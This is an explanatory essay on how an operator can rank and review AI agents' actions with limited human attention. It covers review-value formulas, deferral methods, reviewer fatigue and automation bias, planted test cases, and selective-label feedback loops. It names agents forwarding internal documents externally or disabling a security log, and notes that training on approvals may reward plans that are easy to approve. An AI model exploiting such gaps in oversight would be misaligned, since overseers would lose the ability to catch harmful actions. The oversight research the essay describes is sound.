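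People can spoil good work too. In the earlier example of a company that reviews 1,000 of its agents' 100,000 daily actions, 940 of the selected actions are harmless. If reviewers wrongly block 5% of those, they stop 47 good actions a day in order to catch at most 60 harmful ones. A fuller formula subtracts this cost:

review value = (chance of harm × chance that review prevents it × damage − chance of no harm × chance that review spoils the work × cost of spoiling it) / time

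Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, examined which failing agents were worth rescuing. They replayed runs of the same household tasks up to a chosen point, then separately tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and giving up. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing the task over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. These two groups of points overlapped across the whole range of high scores, so no cutoff could separate them, and recalibrating the scores did not help.

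The researchers then trained a controller on these trials and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper. It handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. Gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help was having the same model check its own answer.

These experiments used a stronger model instead of a person as the helper, and they required an environment researchers could rewind. A company can't unsend an email to find out what would have happened otherwise. But it can still follow the advice in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, and judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. Trying again may be enough after an unlucky run but is unlikely to help if the task is beyond the model.

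### Would a person's view change the decision?

A reviewer may know something the model doesn't and still make no difference to the decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) rank cases by the expected benefit of any change a reviewer's input would make to the decision.

Suppose a hospital treats a patient when treatment has the lower expected cost. If a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, it treats when the probability of disease is above 50%. If a missed disease is five times as bad, it treats above one in six, or about 17%. The hospital can ask a radiologist about either of two patients:

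| | Model's estimate | Estimate after the radiologist's reading | Value, equal costs | Value, missed disease five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 80% (one time in three) or 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Patient B | 10% | 30% (one time in five) or 5% | 0 | 0.16 |

If a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, a review could change only patient A's treatment, because patient B stays untreated whatever the radiologist finds. One time in three, the review raises patient A's estimated chance of disease to 80%. Treating then avoids an expected loss of 0.8 and adds an expected loss of 0.2, so the review is worth 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20. If a missed disease is five times as bad, the hospital treats patient A regardless, so only patient B's review has any value, and it is worth 1/5 × (5 × 0.3 − 0.7) = 0.16. The better use of the radiologist's time switches from patient A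 to patient B, even though the patients and the radiologist's knowledge are the same in both cases.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions. For each radiologist, the correct answer was the majority view of the other four. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should see. With a budget of 10%, the reward gained per 1,000 X-rays was:

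| Costs of error | Decision value | Closeness to the treatment threshold | Model uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 39.2 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

When all errors counted equally, the gain was the number of extra correct decisions, so 100 reviews corrected about 88 decisions under the new ranking and 74 under uncertainty ranking. When missed disease counted as worse than other errors, the new ranking clearly beat uncertainty ranking. But it did little better than picking the cases closest to the threshold, and the two tied for 22 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

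The method gave no useful gain when false alarms were worse than misses. The threshold was then 83%, and the model rarely gave estimates near it. In 18 of the 25 combinations, no reading would have changed a decision. Even among the X-rays on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most, about 97% of decisions would have stayed the same.

Misjudging how bad each kind of error is can waste the whole review budget. The researchers ranked the X-rays once with all errors treated as equally bad and once with missed disease treated as five times as bad. For budgets of up to 20%, the two lists had no cases in common. The method also needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. In one simulation, multiplying or dividing the odds in the model's estimates by about 2.7 made around half of the worthless reviews look valuable.

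For an AI agent, the decision is usually whether to let an action run. If the operator would allow the action without a review, and a reviewer can always tell whether it is harmful, the value of a review equals the expected loss, which is the probability of harm times the damage. The two differ most when reviewers have limited evidence or when the operator would block the action without a review.

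### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a system to decide which cases a model should handle and which should go to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to rejection learning, a 1970 method that sends a person the cases a model is unsure about. In 2018 Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person would do on those cases, which may be just as hard for the reviewer as for the model.

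In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues ranked eye scans by the difference between the doctors' expected error and the algorithm's. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%, but dividing the scans between them could reduce the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the scans. Leaving easy scans to the algorithm freed doctors' time, so more than one doctor could look at a difficult scan.

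Workload limits can change which reviewer should get which case. Suppose Ana would judge case 1 correctly 95% of the time and case 2 90%, while Ben's figures are 90% and 60%. Ana is better at both, but each of them has time for only one. Giving Ana case 1, her best, leaves Ben with case 2, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ana case 2 and Ben case 1 raises that to 1.80.

Alves and colleagues solve this problem for a whole batch of cases at once. They train one model to predict how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, and a second program finds the best assignment of cases to reviewers within each reviewer's limits. The method can also give some errors more weight than others. In simulated fraud reviews with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the weighted error total by an average of 8.4%, though the reduction may differ for real teams.

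Most such systems learn their rules in advance from past data, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts its rule as experts complete reviews. It sends an answer to an expert when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for one more review, which includes the delay to later cases. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a review has a penalty of 0.25 with no delay, the system sends experts every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the review penalty to 0.5, it sends only answers with less than a 50% chance.

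The researchers also found that a model's confidence was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on medical exam questions. A rule that relied on that confidence without correcting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best method. However, their analysis assumes that experts are always right.

With learning to defer, a company could match agents' actions to reviewers, for example by sending database changes to engineers and payments to accountants. It would need records of which reviewers were right about which kinds of action. The method also needs a lot of data. In Shah and colleagues' X-ray test, with equal costs and a 10% budget, a simple deferral model trained on 280 cases did worse than random selection, although a different type of classifier closed most of the gap.

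### Asking people about part of a decision

A reviewer may not need to judge the whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. A language model rated every aspect, and a selection rule chose a few for a person to judge as well.

The rule favours aspects that affect the final decision and on which the model's ratings do not predict the person's. A large gap between the two ratings does not by itself justify a review. If the model always rates clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error without a review. A person's judgement adds a lot when the model gives every paper nearly the same rating for evidence but human ratings vary widely.

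Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using the average reviewer score as the target. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's ratings alone missed that score by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. Evidence, originality and significance were the best three aspects for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked just as well as choosing aspects for each paper.

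The result is probably optimistic. The researchers had no separate human ratings for each aspect, so they used a language model to extract them from reviews by the same people whose scores they were predicting. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, ratings of three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement from all ten. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer still has to read the paper.

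The savings might be larger with agents. Instead of sending a reviewer a 200-step transcript, a company could show them the user's request and a list of files, and ask whether the user agreed to have those files deleted. Automatic permission checkers do poorly at this kind of judgement when users don't state their limits. But the reviewer would miss any harm elsewhere in the transcript.

The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and its ratings hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person judge aspects like ethics, safety and privacy. Doing so took one extra human judgement and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

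### Rare catastrophes and common nuisances

Rare, severe harms cause a similar problem for any ranked queue. Suppose one action has a 1-in-5 chance of annoying a customer, at a cost of $50, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying records worth $10 million. Sorting by probability puts the nuisance first, even though its expected loss is $10, compared with $1,000 for the catastrophe. If both reviews take the same time and are equally likely to prevent the harm, the catastrophe should come first whenever it is more than 2,000 times as costly as the nuisance.

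The least reliable number in this calculation is the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is also $10 and the two actions tie. Few risk scores have been tested on enough actions to support either estimate. A company would need to see about 30,000 similar actions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to be as confident that it was below one in a million.

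Expected loss also assumes that losses add up, one of the conditions Park and colleagues list for reading their scores this way. Annoying 200,000 customers costs $10 million, as much as losing the records once, but a company might absorb the first loss over several years and go bankrupt from the second.

Rating probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying them avoids these estimates, but the result can be badly wrong. The nuisance might get a 4 for probability and a 2 for severity, and the catastrophe a 1 and a 5. The nuisance then scores 8 and the catastrophe 5, even though the catastrophe's expected loss is 100 times as large. Numbering the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep them in the same order, but the catastrophe would then score 16 and the nuisance still 8. Critics raised the same objection to CVSS's formula. It also applies to Park and colleagues' impact weights,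 since nobody measured whether a wrong conclusion does exactly three times as much damage as a wrong number.

### Separate queues and mandatory review

An operator can instead give the most severe actions their own queue and a fixed share of the budget. Reviewers still rank the actions within each queue, but an error in estimating a tiny probability can no longer push every dangerous action below the cutoff. If the severe class is small and software can recognise it, the operator can require review of every action in it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends combining predefined review points with requests that arise while an agent works. A decision tree like SSVC's also avoids multiplying scores.

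Reserving reviews means missing some harmful actions that the ordinary queue would have caught, and the company in the earlier example can estimate how many. Suppose it reserves reviews for 150 actions a day that could each cause a catastrophe, none of which would otherwise have reached the top 1,000. It must then drop the last 150 actions from the ordinary queue. The first 1,000 actions on its list contained 60 harmful ones and the next 1,000 contained 12, so if the rate falls steadily, those 150 reviews would have found between two and nine harmful actions a day.

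If each of the reserved actions has a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, reviewers will find a catastrophic action about every 67 days and miss roughly 120 to 600 ordinary harmful actions in that time. Managers can decide whether that trade is worthwhile, and whether it still would be if the true chance were ten times lower.

Overly broad mandatory classes also tend to use up the review budget. Reviewing every irreversible action, for example, would take up most of the company's reviews, and many of those actions would be routine. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that overly frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. A narrower rule, such as one covering only irreversible changes to customer records, leaves more time for the ranked queue. Such a rule protects only against foreseen dangers, so the company would still need random audits to look for others.

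## What reviewers do with a ranked queue

A ranked queue prevents harm only if the people reading it recognise harm when they see it. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of the harmful items a reviewer sees that the reviewer recognises as harmful. The share of all harm that a queue catches is therefore a product:

share of harm caught = coverage × reviewer sensitivity

In the example of the company whose agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, 60 of the 100 harmful actions are among the 1,000 that people review. Reviewers who recognise 90% of those 60 catch 54. If they recognise only 13.6%, the rate in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, they catch about eight. At that rate, they would catch only about 14 even if a perfect ranking put all 100 harmful actions in the queue. Reviewers who recognised 30% would catch 18 with the company's current ranking.

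### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands:

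| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

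The testers also did worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic published the result when it made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval could not damage their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing there was dangerous. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline compares people who saw it early with other people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the testers blocked. The testers were also trying to finish a coding task, whereas a reviewer with a queue has no other job at that moment. The 13.6% figure is a strong warning about permission prompts, but it doesn't show how a dedicated review team would perform.

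Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission prompts and 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch danger either, since a user may reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature. The gap does suggest that people are willing to read and object when they are asked about the whole task. Planting a dangerous step in some plans would test whether people also catch more harm when they review plans.

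### Following the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to miss what it does not flag. Much of the best evidence comes from mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer), where biopsies and later diagnoses show whether a reading was correct.

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' own accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

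| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures don't show whether AI help does more good than harm, which also depends on how often the suggestions are right.

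A missing warning can mislead people too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* described a pilot study from July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those cases.

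False marks did less damage. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Everyone did the unaided round first, so readers may have become more reluctant to report cancer by the second round, which would explain part of both changes, but the drop on unmarked cancers is large enough to take seriously. A monitor that highlights three suspicious steps in a 200-step agent transcript may save the reviewer time but also make the other 197 look safer than they are.

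### When almost everything is harmless

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening experiment in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of those radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, where half the cases had cancer. Seven of the 15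 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but one would expect radiologists to take more care over what they believe are real patients, which would reduce misses in the clinic.

A person can miss more harmful items because they become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand, but no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

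Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each action is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless actions and 2 for harmful ones. A reviewer who reports everything above 1 catches 84% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers those rates to 50% and about 2%. On the company's queue of 60 harmful and 940 harmless actions, the higher threshold reduces the number of harmful actions caught from 50 to 30 and the number of false alarms from 149 to about 21. The lower threshold is better if missing one harmful action is worse than raising about six false alarms.

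Ranking makes harm less rare in what reviewers see. Only 0.1% of the company's actions are harmful, compared with 6% of those in its queue, so sorting by risk may raise reviewer sensitivity as well as coverage. However, most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used rates of 2–5% as their rare condition, so the rarity of harm probably still lowers sensitivity somewhat at 6%.

Some kinds of harm can also remain very rare in a queue where harm is common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees dozens of careless deletions every day may therefore miss the year's only attempt to disable a security log.

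### Long sessions and fading skills

The belief that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch dates from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss more signals after 30 to 45 minutes. Later laboratory studies often found the same decline, and some industries now limit how long people watch without a break. Evidence from working specialists is less consistent.

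In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts reading the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Sensitivity did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most experts more than two hours. The share of women whom an expert wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. The experts also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. They set their own pace and chose when to rest.

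*Fatigue in radiology* reviews a study of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of serious discrepancies between first and final readings was 2% in the last two hours and 1% in earlier shifts. A second study, of nearly three million examinations, linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more serious discrepancies.

Habit seems more likely than exhaustion to explain the decline among Anthropic's testers, since experts could read 200 mammograms with no loss of sensitivity. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has learned to expect harmless prompts and knows that approving them lets the work continue.

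*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that heavy use of agents also weakens the skills needed to supervise them. When an agent does most of the work, its user gets less practice at the task and becomes less able to judge the result. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for its failures.

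They argue that agents make this worse because the user has to supervise the agent while getting a job done, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests. A company that then trains the agent on its users' approvals may reward plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

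This argument is plausible, but it rests largely on research into older automation and chatbots and on developers' own accounts. The size of the effect on people who review agents for months is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That shows why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

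### Whether reviewers should see the score

A reviewer could use the information in a risk score. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested that showing people the probability behind each output might reduce automation bias, as might teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But a reviewer might adopt the score instead of checking it, and then the review adds nothing.

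One alternative is to keep the reviewer's and the AI's judgements separate and combine them afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading by two radiologists. The study did not compare hidden scores with visible ones, so the gain may have come from the extra reader.

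In a ranked queue, an item's position indicates its score even if the number is hidden. If reviewers have time to read all 1,000 selected actions, the company can shuffle them without changing which ones get read. Reviewers would still know that every action had scored highly enough to reach them, but they could not assume that the last hundred were safe. If time might run out, the company can instead shuffle within successive batches of 100, so that reviewers still read the highest-scoring batches first.

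Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. The company could then show them the score and the monitor's reason, and let them change their decision. The reason may be more useful than the score, since it can direct the reviewer to a single line in a long transcript. Judging first takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Nobody has yet shown how many more harmful agent actions reviewers would catch with the extra time.

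### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that people can work well with a risk ranking comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains.

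*Augmentation or erosion* reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later detection rates and reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. Every examination still had at least one reader, so the workload could have fallen by at most 50%.

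Detection rates alone can't reveal the cancers that both methods missed. The trial therefore followed the women for interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every examination |
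|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did so. The trial therefore shows that cutting reading by 44% did not let many more cancers through, but it doesn't prove that fewer got through.

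The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, since the groups differed by only about 11 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers could be slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble, but two findings are evidence against this. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

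The radiologists did not recall every woman the software ranked as high risk. The Hospitalist reports that the software placed 490 examinations, the top 1%, in its extra-high-risk group. Radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. Ranking also meant that the second reader saw cancer much more often, in one of every 14 examinations that scored 10, compared with about one in 160 overall.

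For anyone copying the design, its most important feature is that at least one person read every examination, however low its score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same version of the software on Norwegian records. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists normally find.

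MASAI's readers were also specialists looking for a well-defined disease, and further tests could correct a mistaken recall. Because the researchers introduced the scores and the marks together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Its design would apply most directly where a person already checks every output, such as AI-written changes to critical software, and the operator must decide which ones need a second reviewer. MASAI did not test using a score to decide which outputs get read at all, which is how the company that reads 1% of its agents' actions uses its score.

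### Planting test cases

An operator can measure reviewer sensitivity by adding items it already knows are harmful. Airports do this with a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use their method in a similar way. None of the radiologists in their study reported recognising an inserted case as artificial.

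The company could create planted actions by adapting real incidents from its records, with new names and dates, and make sure that approving one has no effect. If reviewers recognised 80% of the planted actions, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way with 50 actions and about four points with 400. Planted actions that are more obvious than real ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

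Planted cases might also improve performance by making harm seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, 10% of 250 screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens that always contained one, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted screens. Planting careless deletions may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a data leak.

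In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image along with many planted targets. The workload was the same, but planting raised the target rate from 4% to 44%. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, and observers became no better at telling targets from distractors. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

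The difference may lie in the targets. A T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so searching more carefully adds few false alarms, whereas a faint disc remains ambiguous however long a person looks. Many agent actions are similarly ambiguous, because the reviewer has to decide what the user meant to allow. In those cases, planting increases both detections and false alarms, which may still be worthwhile when the potential harm is serious.

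Reviewing planted cases takes a modest amount of time. To raise the share of harmful actions in its queue from 6% to about 10%, the company would need to plant roughly 44 a day. Within a fixed budget, they would displace 44 real actions from the bottom of the queue, probably including between one and three harmful ones. The planted cases would make up for that loss if they led reviewers to recognise three more of the real harmful actions still in the queue.

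Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards reporting nothing when they learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirms that another item was harmless. Reviewers should hear about the planted cases they missed, but confirming every correct approval could make them less likely to report harm.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss a planted case. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear a bad score have a reason to flag everything, which would catch more planted harms but also send the company many false alarms.

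### Shorter queues, breaks and rotation

Giving reviewers fewer items leaves out some harmful ones, so it helps only if reviewers recognise enough more of the rest to compensate. The company's top 2,000 actions include 72 harmful ones, and its top 1,000 include 60. The same staff could read 2,000 quickly or spend twice as long on each of 1,000. The shorter queue catches more harm if the extra time raises the share of harmful actions reviewers recognise by more than a fifth, for example from 50% to above 60%. Harm is also more common in the shorter queue, which should help reviewers recognise it. The company can test this by planting known harmful cases in both queues.

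The evidence for fixed limits on session length is weaker than their use in industry suggests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport screeners in which one group worked for 20 minutes and another for up to 60, with breaks when they chose. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. In Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' own data, experts recalled more women for further tests just after a break but detected no more cancers. The researchers recommend letting experts choose how long to work, though that advice may not suit people who approve prompts while doing another job.

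Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the knowledge needed to judge the AI's work. They also recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from the approval. That would rule out the usual arrangement for coding agents, in which the user who wants the task finished is also its only reviewer. They did not test these proposals.

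An operator with planted cases could run its own test by assigning some reviewers to rotate and others to continue as before. About 350 planted actions in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in reviewer sensitivity from 60% to 70%. At 44 planted actions a day, that would take just over two weeks. Detecting a loss of skill that builds up over months would take much longer.

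## What is never reviewed is never learned

A reviewer's decision about whether an action was harmful becomes a label that the company can use to train the next version of its risk score. But reviewers label only the actions that the current score ranked high enough for someone to read. If the score rates a harmful kind of action too low, nobody reads or labels it, and the training data for the next version contains no evidence that the rating was wrong.

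Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Released defendants differ from detained ones, partly in ways the records don't show, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may do badly for detained ones. A review queue leaves the opposite gap, because the company gets labels for the actions that look most dangerous and none for those that look safe.

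Leaving actions unreviewed weakens testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that people want to improve. The company in the running example reviews 1,000 of its agents' 100,000 daily actions and misses 40 of the 100 harmful ones. A new score that would have caught those 40 gets no credit for them in a test on reviewed actions, because the 40 were never reviewed and so have no labels.

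*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial remedy called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. If judges receive similar cases, the most lenient might release 90% of defendants while a stricter one releases 70%. An analyst takes the people the lenient judge released and removes those the model considers riskiest, until 70% of the original caseload remains. The outcomes for everyone left are known, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes for the strict judge's defendants. A company could do something similar if one team read the 5% of its actions ranked riskiest and the other teams read only the top 1%. It could then compare scores within the top 5%, but it would learn nothing about the 95% that no team reads.

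### How the loop runs

Suppose the company's agents begin forwarding internal documents to outside addresses, which they rarely did when the company trained its score.

1. The score rates the forwarded documents as low-risk because few harmful examples in its training data resemble them.
2. They fall below the cutoff, and reviewers spend the day on familiar problems such as careless deletions.
3. Reviewers label more deletions as harmful and label no forwarded documents at all.
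4. The company retrains the score on these labels. Deletions keep their high ratings and forwarded documents keep their low ones.
5. Efficiency stays the same or improves, so managers see no sign of trouble.

The damage is greater if the company treats every unread action as harmless when it retrains the model. In a month, reviewers would receive 1,800 harmful actions, while another 1,200 would enter the training data labeled "harmless". The model would then be trained on the wrong label for two-fifths of the harmful examples.

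Leaving unread actions out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example that can be told as a story about loans. One group contains 90% of applicants, another contains 10%, and everyone in both would repay. The lender's model has a single setting. Turning it up raises the small group's predicted chance of repaying and lowers the large group's by the same amount. With full information, the best setting is zero, which treats the groups alike. But a lender that starts slightly above zero accepts only the small group, sees all of them repay, and turns the setting up to its maximum. After one round of retraining, the model is as far from the right answer as it can get, even though no applicant changed their behaviour.

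A model with a separate setting for each group would avoid that mistake, but it would still have no information about the large group, because the lender never accepts its members.

### Runaway feedback in policing

The loop can also develop when selection is partly random. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that decides each day which of two areas a police officer visits. The model is an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. The software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

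If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so the software may by chance settle on sending the officer to one area nine days in ten. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the second area. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, which makes further visits more likely, and crimes in the first area go unrecorded because the officer isn't there to see them. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, one district should have received 56.7% of visits but ended up with all of them.

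Reports from residents weaken this effect because they arrive wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the result, which gives these figures:

| Crime rates in areas A and B | Weight on residents' reports | Share of visits A should get | Share A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | none | 48% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | 10% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
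| 10% and 30% | 50% | 25% | 18% |

Even a little outside evidence prevents the complete collapse, but the error remains large when the areas differ a lot. The formula assumes that the crime rates residents report match the true rates in both areas, which the researchers doubt.

They also propose a correction. If the officer visits area A 90% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in area B. In their simulations, this brought the split close to the true crime rates.

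The correction works because both areas still get some visits. Under a strict cutoff, the company's lower-ranked actions have no chance of review, so there are no labels from them to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same objection to standard corrections for biased samples, which assume that every case has some chance of entering the training data. That is rarely true when people choose the cases.

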